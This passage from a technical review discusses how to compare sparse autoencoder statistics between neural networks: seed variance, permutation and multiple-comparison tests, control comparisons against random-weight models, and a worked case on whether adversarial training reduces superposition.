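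Counting SAEs instead of models is an easy mistake to miss, because SAEs trained on the same model agree closely. Suppose a researcher trains one model per method and ten SAEs on each model. If the statistic has a standard deviation of 3 across the SAEs on each model, the difference between the methods appears to have a standard error of 1.3. The true standard error is 8.6, because models trained with different seeds also vary. A difference of 8 between the two models would therefore be less than one standard error, although the researcher would calculate it as six.

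A simple way to avoid this is to average the statistic over the SAEs on each model, then treat each model as one data point. The spread of these averages already includes both sources of variation. The studies of SAE seeds described above all hold the language model fixed, so they estimate σ_S but not σ_M. A confidence interval computed over documents also leaves out σ_M, since it covers only the choice of text.

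The best number of SAEs per model depends on what each costs to train. For a fixed budget, the variance is lowest at

s = (σ_S/σ_M) · √(cost of a model / cost of an SAE)

In the example, this gives two SAEs per model if training a model takes 16 times as much compute as training an SAE, and five if it takes 100 times as much.

The number of models also limits what a significance test can show. A permutation test shuffles the method labels and measures how often the shuffled labels give a gap at least as large as the observed one. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* gives the smallest possible two-sided p-value with n runs per group as 2 divided by the number of ways to choose n runs from 2n. If the runs are models, this minimum is 0.1 for three models per method and 0.029 for four. A comparison with three models per method therefore can't reach the usual 0.05 level on this test,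 however large the gap.

What counts as a separate model depends on the claim. Five fine-tuning runs from one base model can support a claim about fine-tuning that model, but a claim about fine-tuning in general needs several base models, because runs from the same base model share its peculiarities.

### Pairing models and SAEs

Sharing some of the randomness between the two methods can make a comparison more precise. A researcher could start one standard and one adversarially trained network from the same initial weights, train both on the same data in the same order, and repeat this with five different seeds. The analysis then uses the difference within each of the five pairs, so any effect of the seed that is equal for both networks cancels out.

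In the example with five models per method and two SAEs per model, the difference between the methods has a standard error of 4.0 without pairing. Pairing lowers this to 3.0 if the model deviations within a pair have a correlation of 0.5, but does not reduce the standard error if the correlation is zero. With pairing, each pair is one data point, so a permutation test can only swap the labels within each pair. The smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/2ⁿ for n pairs, which is 0.063 for five pairs and 0.031 for six.

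If the two layers have the same width, their SAEs can also share randomness by starting from the same weights and receiving the same tokens in the same order. This could reduce the noise in a difference between totals, but it can be misleading when testing whether latents match. Paulo and Belrose learned from Gemma Scope's developers that every SAE in that collection started from the same seed. They suspect that this partly explains an earlier study's success in matching latents between layers of Gemma 2. A latent that appears in both SAEs is weaker evidence of a common feature if the SAEs started from the same weights than if they started from independent ones.

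Data order is a separate source of variation. Both large studies of latents kept it fixed, so their rates reflect only the effect of the SAE's initial weights. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* uses a set of SAEs that can separate the two sources. Six differ in both initial weights and data order, while another two share their initial weights and differ only in data order. If the two with shared weights resemble each other much more than the six do, most of the variation comes from the initial weights.

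### Many layers and many statistics

Comparing five statistics at 12 layers requires 60 tests. If the methods don't differ, about three of the p-values will still fall below 0.05 on average. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.0008. A permutation test needs at least seven models per method to produce a p-value below that.

Correcting for multiple tests can change a result substantially. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* reports 48 paired tests comparing smaller training budgets with the full one on Gemma-2-2B. Of these, 17 have p-values below 0.05, but only six have p-values below the corrected threshold of about 0.001, and all six involve ReLU SAEs. The tests pair SAEs with the same settings on one language model, so even those six show only that an effect recurs across SAE settings, and don't establish whether it recurs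 across language models.

Bonferroni is stricter than necessary when the tests are correlated, as they are for neighbouring layers or for L0 and mean density. An alternative is to shuffle the method labels of whole models, keeping each model's 60 results together. For each shuffle, the researcher records the largest of the 60 gaps between methods, measured in standard errors. The p-value is the fraction of shuffles in which this gap is at least as large as the largest gap in the real data. This test accounts for the correlation, and five models per method are enough to reach a p-value of 0.008.

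It also helps to choose one statistic and one layer as the main test before looking at the results, and to label the others as exploratory. If the researcher needs pilot runs to choose the layer or the sparsity penalty, the final test should exclude the models from those runs.

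## Control comparisons that show whether a statistic tracks what a model learned

A significance test can show that a gap between two models is larger than chance would produce, but not what caused it. To find out, a researcher can run the whole procedure on pairs where the answer is known. In a null pair, the two sides don't differ in any way that should matter. A known-difference pair compares a trained model with one that has random weights, and a planted-difference pair uses synthetic data with a known number of extra features.

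### Null pairs

The best null pair is two models trained by the same method from different seeds. Suppose five such networks have 5,100, 5,250, 5,300, 5,420 and 5,600 effective features. The ten gaps between them range from 50 to 500, and four are at least 300. A gap of 300 between a standard and an adversarially trained network would therefore not be unusual. The ten gaps carry less information than ten independent observations, because each network appears in four of them.

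If retraining the model takes too much compute, retraining only the SAEs gives a weaker null, because it leaves out the variation between model seeds. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) repeated its experiments with SAEs trained from three random initializations and got nearly identical aggregate results.

A null pair can also come from a single model. Take its activations x and make a second set, x′ = αQx, where Q is a rotation and α a constant. Any SAE for the first set has an exact counterpart for the second, with encoder weights W_enc Qᵀ, decoder weights QW_dec, and biases α b_enc and αQb_dec. Its latent activations and reconstructions are

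z′ = αz  x̂′ = αQx̂

The two SAEs have the same L0, densities, explained variance and effective features. If the procedure's values for the two sets differ by more than the spread between SAE seeds, the procedure caused the difference.

This test also detects problems other than a missing scale correction. For example, standardising each dimension gives different results before and after a rotation. If a model has massive activations in two dimensions, standardising shrinks those two. After a random rotation spreads the large values over all the dimensions, standardising shrinks them all by a similar amount. Optimisers such as Adam, which adjust the step size separately for each weight, can also behave differently after a rotation.

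Similarity scores between dictionaries need a random baseline, because even random dictionaries have some similar latents by chance. For a given direction in 768 dimensions, the closest of 16,384 random directions has a cosine similarity of about 0.14. In 3,072 dimensions it is about 0.07, so the same score is stronger evidence of a real match in the wider layer. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu trained SAEs on a small transformer that does arithmetic modulo 113. Reconstruction stopped improving by epoch 20, but the average best-match similarity between seeds kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs and reached 0.73, which is 2.44 times the value for random dictionaries. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* also describes cases where reconstruction appears to have converged while decoder similarity is within 1.5% of the random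 value.

### Trained models against random ones

A model with random weights has learned nothing, so a statistic meant to reflect learned features should distinguish it from a trained model. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran this test on Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

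They compared each trained model with three random versions. The first used the model's actual weights from before training. For the other two, they replaced trained weight matrices with Gaussian noise that matched each matrix's mean and variance. One of these kept the trained token embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input), and the other replaced them too. As a further control, they fed the trained model a new random vector at every position, so a token had a different vector each time it appeared.

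Every version got TopK SAEs with 32 active latents and an expansion factor of 64. For each of 100 latents per SAE, a language model wrote a description based on text that activated the latent. It then used the description to judge whether highlighted tokens in other examples activated the latent.

In Pythia-6.9B, the explanation scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control with random inputs scored close to chance. Explained variance and the cosine similarity between activations and reconstructions were also broadly similar for trained and random models. Explanation scores separated trained from random models better when the models were small. Random versions of Pythia-70M scored relatively low, and Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that such scores distinguish a trained one-layer transformer from a random one.

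The share of loss recovered is not useful for comparing a trained model with a random one. A random model predicts text very badly whether or not an SAE replaces its activations, so there is hardly any performance to recover.

The choice of random model matters too. Random models whose weights had the same mean and variance as the trained model's resembled it more than the version from the start of training did, especially in the total activation of the latents in larger models. Heap and colleagues suspect that this reflects the size of the weights, which can change greatly during training. A statistic could therefore differ between a trained and an untrained model just because it responds to scale. Matching the mean and variance of the weights makes the test harder and fairer.

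### Why random models give good scores

Text is already sparse, since any particular word or topic appears only occasionally. Suppose the input to a layer is x = Dz, where z holds a few active features and D their directions. A layer with random weights W turns this into

Wx = (WD)z

When a random linear layer receives sparse input, the same few features stay active and only their directions change, so an SAE can find a sparse description of the output even though the layer has learned nothing. Real layers are not linear, but in toy experiments Heap and colleagues found that the outputs of a random two-layer network were relatively sparse even when its inputs were Gaussian noise. They did not settle whether random transformers mostly preserve the sparsity of the text or add to it.

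Two models might compress equally well just because both pass on the structure of the same text, which limits what a comparison of compressibility can show.

### Measures that separate them

Heap and colleagues found a clearer difference in how many different tokens activate a latent. For each latent, they computed the entropy of how its activation is divided among the tokens in its top examples. A latent that activates only on the token "tasks" has an entropy of 0.

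In the trained models, entropy rose with depth as latents responded to broader patterns. For example, one latent in layer 8 of Pythia-6.9B fires on phrases about economic development. In the random models, entropy stayed low, and many latents each fired on a single word, such as "small" or "trainers".

The control with random inputs also had high entropy, so high entropy alone isn't evidence of learned features. The control's latents fired on many tokens with no pattern that a description could capture. Only the trained model had latents that fired on many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions, so entropy and description accuracy are more informative together than either alone.

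Reproducibility across SAE seeds also separates trained models from random ones. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs with the same settings on GPT-2 and on a randomly initialised copy. Over a wide range of matching thresholds, a large share of latents remained stable for the trained model, but that share collapsed for the random model. Explanation scores could still be high for the random model.

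### Why SAEBench found a difference

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) introduced eight tests of SAE quality. SAEs for the trained Pythia-1B generally scored significantly higher than SAEs for a randomly initialised version of the model. The only exception was on targeted probe perturbation (TPP), which removes the latents most closely tied to one class, such as a profession, and checks whether classifiers for that class lose more accuracy than classifiers for other classes.

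This is compatible with Heap and colleagues' results, mainly because the two studies used different measures. Many SAEBench tests measure whether latents correspond to concepts that people chose, such as professions, sentiment or the first letter of a word. A random model represents many of these concepts poorly, so its SAE would score low even if the SAE captured everything in the activations. Explained variance doesn't depend on whether the activations contain those concepts.

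Both studies report explanation scores, but their setups differ. SAEBench used a randomly initialised model, which Heap and colleagues found easier to tell from a trained one than models with matched weight statistics are. SAEBench also scores 1,000 latents per SAE by default, while Heap and colleagues scored 100. The larger sample cuts the standard error by a factor of about 3.2, so a modest difference could be significant in SAEBench but hard to see in the other study.

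Karvonen and colleagues warn that most of their metrics are meant for comparing SAEs on the same model. In TPP, for example, removing latents can lower a classifier's accuracy by up to 45 points if it starts at 95% and chance is 50%. A classifier on a random model might start at 65% and have only 15 points to lose, so the scores from the two models are on different scales.

The problem also affects comparisons between trained models. In SAEBench, Matryoshka SAEs, which learn nested dictionaries of increasing size, beat other SAE types on one test of separating concepts in Gemma-2-2B, but not in Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues attribute the difference to weaker representations of the tested concepts in the smaller model. Comparisons of these scores across models should also report how well a classifier does on the raw activations. If the model with the higher SAE score also has the better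 classifier results, the difference in SAE scores may have little to do with the SAEs.

### Planted differences

A trained model differs much more from a random-weight model than from a fine-tuned version of itself, so a statistic can pass the random-weight test and still miss the differences that fine-tuning makes. Synthetic data can show how small a difference the statistic detects.

The researcher makes synthetic activations by drawing random feature directions, giving each a firing rate, and summing the active ones. A second dataset has the same features plus a known number of new ones. Both datasets go through the same scaling and SAE training as the real models' activations. The researcher then increases the number of new features until the gap in the statistic between the two datasets exceeds the gaps in a null pair, which gives the smallest difference the statistic can detect. The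 new features also raise the average number of features active per input, so the test should include a version that lowers the other features' firing rates to keep that average constant.

Whether a statistic can detect added features depends heavily on how often they fire. Korznikov and colleagues used synthetic data with 3,200 features, about 20 of them active on an average input. Most SAE types recovered only 7–9% of the features at about 71% explained variance. Firing rates ranged from 3 in a million to 6 in 100. Adding 320 features, or 10% more, with rates in the lowest tenfold range (3 to 32 in a million) would add about 0.004 active features per input, or 0.02% of the total. An SAE that missed all the new features would lose only about 0.0002 of explained variance, well below the spread of 0.001 between seeds in one earlier example. If the new features had rates from the whole range,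 they would add about two active features per input and be much easier to detect.

A planted test can also include a perfect SAE built from the true features. Chanin tested SAEBench's metrics this way on synthetic data with 16,384 known features, using the 4,096 most frequent as the perfect SAE's latents. This SAE scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs on spurious correlation removal, which checks whether removing a few latents corrects a biased classifier. TPP scores at the usual setting had almost no correlation with how well the latents matched the true features.

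Even a valid score can stop being informative near its maximum. In the same study, classifiers using 16 latents detected individual features with over 99% accuracy for almost every trained SAE, but the average similarity between latents and true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Two SAEs could therefore have nearly the same accuracy even when one had recovered the features much better.

### Randomising the autoencoder

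Korznikov and colleagues also tested partly random SAEs on a fully trained language model. They trained some SAEs with a fixed random decoder and others with a fixed random encoder. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, decoder directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their random starting points.

The best partly random SAEs came close to fully trained ones on several measures, with 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for classifiers that read one latent, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. Causal editing changes one fact in the model's output, such as the country Paris is in, while leaving others alone. But these figures don't all come from the same baseline, as the results for BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B show:

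| SAE | Explained variance | One-latent classifier | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

No baseline matches the trained SAE on every measure. In tests with three seeds, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for the classifiers and 20 of 30 for causal editing.

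The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a component of 0.6 along something it learned, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, and in a layer with 2,304 dimensions that is far more than chance would give. This objection weakens the result but does not remove it. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the limit to 0.95, which reduces the possible learned component to 0.31, the causal editing score fell only from 0.728 to 0.681 and the classifier score from 0.659 to 0.637.

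*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* provides some evidence on the other side. In every setting it tested, SAEs with random decoders had more active latents than trained ones and still left more variance unexplained. One set of random-decoder SAEs averaged 1,177 active latents, compared with 552 for the densest trained SAEs. Learned directions clearly improve compression, whether or not they improve the other scores.

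Korznikov and colleagues conclude that current metrics cannot confirm that an SAE has learned meaningful features. They are criticizing the metrics, and they leave open whether SAEs can learn such features.

Explained variance reliably distinguished learned SAE directions from random ones, but in the Pythia experiments it often failed to distinguish trained models from randomised ones. A researcher who validates a statistic only by randomising the SAE could therefore choose one that is nearly useless for comparing models.

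### What the results allow

When two models have equal statistics, that is evidence they are similar only if the statistic changes with the kind of difference in question. A gap between their statistics is evidence of a difference only if it is larger than the gaps found in a null pair, meaning two models that don't differ in that way.

| Result of the control | What a researcher can conclude |
|---|---|
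| Models that differ only in seed have gaps as large as the real one | The real gap could be seed variation |
| A rotated and rescaled copy gives a different value | The procedure needs fixing before any comparison |
| Trained and random models have similar values | Equal values are no evidence that two models learned similar things |
| Trained and random models have different values | The statistic responds to training, or to something that changes with it, such as weight size |
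| Planted features leave the statistic unchanged | A null result can't rule out that many extra features at those firing rates |
| Planted features change the statistic, and the real gap exceeds the null gaps | The models probably differ in something the statistic measures, which may or may not be the number of features |

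## A worked case: does adversarial training reduce superposition?

Two studies from 2025 used SAE statistics to test whether making a network harder to fool also reduces its superposition. Gorton and Lewis concluded that it does. Bereska and colleagues found that the number of effective features falls in some networks and rises in others.

An adversarial example is an input with a small change, often invisible to a person, that makes a network give the wrong answer. A common way to find one is projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker works out how each pixel affects the network's loss, moves the pixels a small step in the direction that increases the loss, trims the total change if it exceeds a limit ε, and repeats. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes only one step.

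Adversarial training teaches a network with images altered to fool it, paired with their correct labels, and can make it far more robust to such attacks. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) reports that, on the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits, adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from 0.04% to 94.43%, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 99.56% to 99.41%.

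### Why overlapping features could be a weakness

With overlapping feature directions v of length 1 and feature strengths a, a network's reading for feature j is

aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ·vᵢ)

where the sum is what the reading picks up from all the other features. On ordinary inputs most features are off, so the sum is small. An attacker can make it large by changing many features slightly. Suppose one feature has an overlap of 0.1 with each of 100 others, and the attacker raises each of those by 0.05. Each one adds only 0.005 to the reading, but together they add 0.5.

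In the small networks of *Toy Models of Superposition*, vulnerability to attack more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely tracked the number of features per dimension. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in a toy classifier with a two-dimensional hidden layer. The classifier's accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% with two classes to 11.1% with eight.

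They then trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and passed the representation through a narrow layer just before the output. The output weights give each class a direction in that layer, so the overlaps can be measured without an SAE. Narrowing the layer from ten dimensions to two raised the average overlap from 0.12 to 0.61. The overlaps also predicted much better how an attack would shift the scores of classes other than the original and the target (the correlation rose from 0.16 to 0.89).

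However, accuracy under attack was very low at every width, at 13.8% with ten dimensions and 11.5% with two. Overlap between classes shaped the attacks on these networks, but networks with little overlap were almost as easy to fool as those with more. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability, and accept that other causes exist. Adversarial training could therefore make a network robust without reducing superposition.

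### Lower reconstruction error in robust networks

Gorton and Lewis began with toy models that compress 100 known features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. They trained 30 models, varying how often each feature appeared, from every input to a tenth of them. They trained a second set half on clean inputs and half on inputs attacked with changes of up to 10% of the input's length. At the same sparsity, the adversarially trained models represented fewer features per dimension, and their features overlapped about half as much.

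This is good evidence about the toy models, because their weights show the superposition directly. But the adversarially trained models were often more robust than their level of superposition predicted, and Gorton and Lewis suspect that the arrangement of the overlaps matters as well as the amount.

For a realistic test, Gorton and Lewis used ResNet-18 image classifiers that other researchers had trained on ImageNet. One was trained normally, and the others were trained adversarially with image changes of length up to 1, 3 or 5. The SAEs had eight times as many latents as the layer has channels and were trained on activations standardised separately for each model. TopK SAEs with k = 8, 16 and 32 consistently reconstructed the activations of the more robust models with lower error, which Gorton and Lewis interpret as a sign of less superposition.

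They also counted active latents on clean and attacked images. These counts must come from their L1-penalised SAEs, since TopK fixes the number. In the network's last stage, L0 was 126 on clean images, 128 under FGSM and 351 under PGD, a 2.8-fold increase. In earlier stages the increase under PGD was between 1.1-fold and 1.4-fold. (An earlier version of the paper showed larger differences because of a bug in the plotting code.)

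Gorton and Lewis expected this increase because an attack that exploits interference should activate many features at once. But an SAE trained on clean images may also activate more latents on any unusual input, or on one with larger activations. Adding random noise of the same size as the attack to the images would help distinguish these explanations. Stevinson and colleagues include such noise in a preliminary SAE study of the image model CLIP, where accuracy was 98% on noisy images and zero on attacked ones.

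The width of the last stage is also in doubt. Gorton and Lewis give 2,048 channels, but Stevinson and colleagues give 512 for ResNet-18 and 2,048 for the larger ResNet-50. If 512 is right, the attacked images activate more than two-thirds as many latents as the layer has dimensions. That would be too dense to infer much about separate features from the count.

More importantly, the increase in L0 measures the effect of an attack on a network, not the effect of adversarial training. To study the effect of training, a researcher would have to compare the increase across the four levels of robustness.

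### More effective features in some networks, fewer in others

Bereska and colleagues trained many more networks, most of them much smaller. They used perceptrons and convolutional networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), with 2, 3, 5 or 10 classes, and ResNet-18 at several widths on CIFAR-10. They measured the number of effective features F, the entropy-based count, and divided it by its value in the same kind of network without adversarial training.

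With two classes, adversarial training raised F to as much as twice the baseline. With ten classes, it often lowered F, by up to 60%. The effect also depended on network size. In networks with one hidden layer, F fell on every task when the layer had 8 units, but rose even with ten classes when the layer had 512. In the standard-width ResNet-18, F fell by up to half in the early layers and rose up to fourfold in the late ones. At a quarter of that width, the increase in the late layers disappeared.

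They explain this by the ratio of a task's demands to the network's capacity. A network with spare capacity adds features that help it resist attacks, while one without it drops features. They call these the abundance and scarcity regimes.

For each network, Bereska and colleagues fitted a straight line to F against the attack strength ε used in training, from 0 to 0.3. They then tested whether the slope depended on the number of classes and network size. Each step up in difficulty, for example from three classes to five, lowered the slope by about 0.75, which at ε = 0.3 is a difference of 22% of the baseline F.

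A straight line summarizes some of these results poorly. With three classes, weak adversarial training often raised F and strong training lowered it below the baseline. If F is 1, 1.3, 1.1 and 0.8 times the baseline at the four strengths, the fitted slope is −0.8, so the network counts as losing features even though the weakest training raised F by 30%.

They also fitted each line to measurements on clean and attacked images together. A network trained at ε = 0.2 contributes one value of F from clean images and another from images attacked at ε = 0.2, so the attacked images change along with the network. If attacks activate more latents, as in the ImageNet networks, F on attacked images could rise with ε even if the networks were all the same. The two values also come from the same network, so they aren't independent observations. The plots show clean and attacked images separately, and the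 clean curves are better evidence about the networks.

The single slope for each network is an average over its layers, weighted by parameter count. In a standard ResNet-18, the last of the four stages has about three-quarters of the parameters, so the average mostly reflects that stage, where F rose the most, and hides the fall in the early layers. The finding that wider ResNets gain more features is also based on only four widths.

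**Scale.** The SAEs have an L1 penalty of 0.1, and the appendix on their training lists no rescaling of the activations. If adversarial training makes a layer's activations larger, the same penalty has less effect, and F can rise for that reason alone. The SAEs use the same weights for the encoder and decoder, but that doesn't prevent this effect.

If half of the 100 latents in the earlier example (at right angles, with λ = 2) have a mean coefficient of 1 and the other half have a mean of 0.25, the penalty keeps the weaker half almost entirely inactive, so F is about 53. Doubling all the activations raises F to about 61.

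Gorton and Lewis describe the differences in activations between their robustness levels as slight. Differences that small could explain some of the small changes in F, but are unlikely to explain a fourfold increase unless the penalty was suppressing most of the latents in the ordinary network.

The dictionaries were only four times the layer's width, and F cannot exceed the dictionary size. An F that quadrupled must therefore have started at or below the width, with at most one effective feature per dimension. By the definition Bereska and colleagues use, that layer had no superposition before adversarial training.

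It may not have had any superposition afterwards either, since an increase from 0.2 to 0.8 effective features per dimension is also fourfold but stays below the threshold of 1. The robustness results are ratios to the baseline, so they don't show which layers crossed that threshold. They are better evidence about the number of effective features than about superposition.

### The two set-ups side by side

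| | Gorton and Lewis | Bereska and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Statistic | Reconstruction error at fixed k; L0 on clean and attacked images | Effective features, relative to no adversarial training |
| SAE type | TopK and L1-penalised ReLU, 8 latents per channel | L1-penalised ReLU with tied weights, 4 latents per dimension |
| Scaling | Standardised separately for each model | None listed |
| Data | ImageNet | MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 |
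| Attack strength in training | Total length of 0, 1, 3 or 5 | ε of 0, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3; probably much lower on CIFAR-10 |
| Replication | One network per level; no repeated SAE seeds reported | Three seeds per setting |

The attack strengths are hard to compare. A change of length 5, spread evenly over an ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels, alters each colour value by only 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1. On MNIST, ε conventionally limits the change to each pixel, so the strongest attacks could alter every pixel by 0.3.

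Bereska and colleagues give no separate range of ε for CIFAR-10, but their slopes suggest that it was well below 0.3. The widest ResNet has a slope of almost 80, so at ε = 0.3, F would have to rise by 24 times its baseline, far more than the fourfold changes they describe. At ε = 8/255, a common choice for CIFAR-10, it would rise by 2.5 times the baseline.

Neither study has enough replication to settle a general claim about adversarial training. The L0 averages in the ImageNet study have standard errors of about 0.1, but these account only for the choice of 100,000 images, not for variation between networks or between SAEs. Bereska and colleagues use three seeds per setting, which is better but still too few for a permutation test on any single setting. They gain power by combining settings, but their results for perceptrons alone were weak, with p-values around 0.09.

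### Does lower error mean less superposition?

The ImageNet result depends on reading lower SAE error as less superposition. Gorton and Lewis give three reasons why superposition should raise the error. A layer with more superposition has more features for the SAE to learn. More of them will be active on any one input. And when directions are crowded together, the SAE will sometimes represent one strong feature as several others, or miss weak ones.

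All three are plausible, but they show only that superposition can raise the error. The conclusion also requires that nothing else changed the error. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge this and say they have no hypothesis about what other change to the model would lower it.

Correlation between the channels is one such change. Suppose a layer has two channels whose activations follow a Gaussian distribution with correlation ρ, and each channel is standardised to a variance of 1. The data have no sparse features, and two channels need only two directions, so there is no superposition at any ρ.

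The principal directions are (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, with variances of 1 + ρ and 1 − ρ. Give a TopK SAE four latents, one pointing each way along each direction, and let one be active at a time. If u and v are the components of an input along the two directions, the SAE keeps the larger one and loses the smaller. The total variance is 2, so the unexplained share is

E[min(u², v²)] / 2

With ρ = 0, this is 1/2 − 1/π, or about 18%. With ρ = 0.8, most of the variance lies along the first direction, so the lost component is usually small and the share falls to about 7%. The error drops by more than half with no change in superposition. Standardising each channel doesn't prevent this, because it leaves the correlation in place.

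Robust training might well change correlations in this way. *Truth or Backpropaganda* (2019) discusses an earlier claim that adversarial training gives networks low-rank weight matrices, which would confine activations to fewer directions. In *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning* (2025), a layer-by-layer training method produced networks that were more robust than ordinary ones and had variance concentrated in fewer directions.

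*Parseval Networks* (2017) reports two methods that both made a network more robust. With one method, the activations of two upper layers used only 0.4% of the available dimensions, while with the other they used 81% and 56%. An SAE could probably reconstruct the first network's activations much more easily, whatever its features were.

Lower reconstruction error could even accompany more interference. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers with increasing weight decay, which penalises large weights. The number of principal components needed to explain 95% of the variance fell from 29 to 6, which should make the activations easier to reconstruct. Over the same range, the overlaps between classes predicted the structure of attacks much better, with the correlation rising from 0.14 to 0.79.

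The SAE error also depends on how many features are active on each image. If an image activates 16 equally strong features that are nearly at right angles, a TopK SAE with k = 8 can explain about half of the activation's squared length. If it activates only 10, the SAE can explain about 80%, even if the total number of features is the same in both networks. In the toy models, sparser features lead to more superposition, so a drop in the number of active features could lower the SAE error while superposition rises.

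Gorton and Lewis add that their hypothesis deserves credit for predicting a surprising result, even if someone later proposes another explanation. It deserves some credit, but a successful prediction is strong evidence only if the result would have been unlikely if the hypothesis were false, and earlier work had already given reasons to expect robust networks to have simpler activations. The result is much weaker evidence than their toy-model results, where they could measure superposition directly.

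### Could both results be true?

Both results could be true because the tasks differ. ImageNet has 1,000 classes and ResNet-18 is a fairly small network for it, so the explanation based on task demands and capacity predicts that the network will lose features there. The toy models in the first study are also short of capacity, since they have to fit 100 features into 20 dimensions. CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, which leaves the same type of network more room to add features.

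This reconciliation is plausible, but nobody has tested it on ImageNet with the same statistic. The two results could also hold for a single network. If adversarial training reduces the number of features active on each image from 16 to 10 and spreads their use more evenly over the whole set, reconstruction error at k = 8 falls while F rises. One study would then report less superposition and the other more. Computing both statistics on the same SAEs would show whether the disagreement comes from the networks or the measures.

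### A design that would settle the question

The experiment should vary task difficulty and network capacity while keeping the images the same. Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes of small pictures, which a researcher could merge into 50 or 10 broader groups. Training ResNet-18 at a quarter, one and two times its normal width on each of the three versions gives nine settings. Each setting needs an ordinary network, one trained on weak attacks and one trained on strong attacks, since the effect may reverse between weak and strong attacks. All three should start from the same weights. Repeating this with six seeds, the fewest that let a paired test within one setting reach the 0.05 level, requires 162 networks.

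All the SAEs should train on activations from the same clean images, with the activations centred and multiplied by one scalar per network. A separate analysis should compare attacked images with images that have random noise of the same size as the attack. Each layer needs TopK SAEs over a range of k and L1-penalised SAEs at matched L0. Both types should have dictionaries of 4, 8 and 16 times the layer's width and be trained with two seeds. The results for each SAE should include reconstruction error, F, and F per dimension, so that a rise in the number of features isn't mistaken for the start of superposition.

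Two controls are especially important. The first is to generate Gaussian data with the same mean and covariance as each network's activations and train the same SAEs on it. If the robust network's Gaussian data are easier to reconstruct than the other network's, by the same amount as with the real activations, the covariance explains the lower error.

The second is a known change in overlap. The researcher trains networks with a narrow layer before the output, as Stevinson and colleagues did, and varies the width of that layer. The overlap between classes, measured from the output weights, then shows how much interference each network has. A statistic that doesn't increase with this overlap is a poor measure of superposition. Measuring the overlap in the adversarially trained networks would also provide evidence that doesn't depend on an SAE, although only for the last layer.

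A good main test is whether the change in F within each matched set of networks, averaged over layers with equal weights, depends on width and number of labels. If F falls in all nine settings, and error falls by more than expected from the Gaussian data, adversarial training probably reduces superposition in general. If F rises in the wide networks with few labels and falls in the narrow ones with many, that supports the account based on task and capacity. If error falls while F rises in the same networks, at least one of the two is a poor measure of superposition, and the networks with the narrow layer should help show which.

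## Matching features between dictionaries and reusing one dictionary on both models

To find which features two models share, researchers either train an SAE on each model and match the latents, or run one SAE on both models and compare how its latents respond. Summary statistics such as reconstruction error and effective features can't identify shared features.

### Three measures of similarity

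Every latent has a direction, a pattern of activation across inputs and an effect on the model's output. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, define a similarity for each. Write h for a latent's activation and d for its decoder direction, scaled to length 1. Decoder similarity is the cosine d₁·d₂. Activation similarity is

E[h₁h₂] / √(E[h₁²] E[h₂²])

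where the averages run over the same inputs. It is 1 if the two activations are always proportional and 0 if the latents never fire together. For causal similarity, the researcher removes each latent's contribution from the activations, records how the output changes on every input, and takes the cosine between the two sets of changes.

| Similarity | Requirement | Base model and fine-tuned version | Independently trained models |
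|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder | A common activation space | Yes, if fine-tuning left the space mostly in place | No |
| Activation | The same text at the same positions | Yes | Yes, with a common tokenizer or aligned tokens |
| Causal | The same text and comparable outputs | Yes | Yes, with a common vocabulary |

Nothing makes independently trained models use the same axes. Even for the rotated copy in the null test described earlier, where every latent has an exact counterpart, the decoder cosines may be no higher than chance. The cosine is undefined between layers of different widths.

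One remedy is to learn a map from one model's activations to the other's. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) did this with affine maps (a matrix plus a constant vector) and used them to transfer SAE weights between models of different sizes. Decoder directions can be compared by cosine after such a mapping, but a low cosine could mean that the map is inaccurate in that region.

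Suvorikova and colleagues prove that decoder and activation similarity can disagree completely, even when the reconstruction is perfect. Suppose the activations vary in strength along a single direction, and one latent fires when the strength is at most 2 while another fires when it is higher. Both latents have the same direction, so their decoder similarity is 1. Their activation similarity is 0 because they never fire together. Conversely, suppose two directions at right angles always have equal strength, and each has its own latent. The decoder similarity is then 0 and the activation similarity is 1.

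If the output depends linearly on the layer, causal similarity equals activation similarity times the cosine between the two directions' effects on the output, so it can't exceed activation similarity. It can be negative even for latents with nearly identical activations and directions. For example, the directions (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) have a cosine of 0.98, but if the output doesn't depend on the first coordinate, they push the output in opposite directions.

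These cases are extreme, but a match on one measure is not enough to call two latents the same feature. For independently trained models, the practical choice is to match latents by activation and then test the most important pairs by intervention.

### One partner or several

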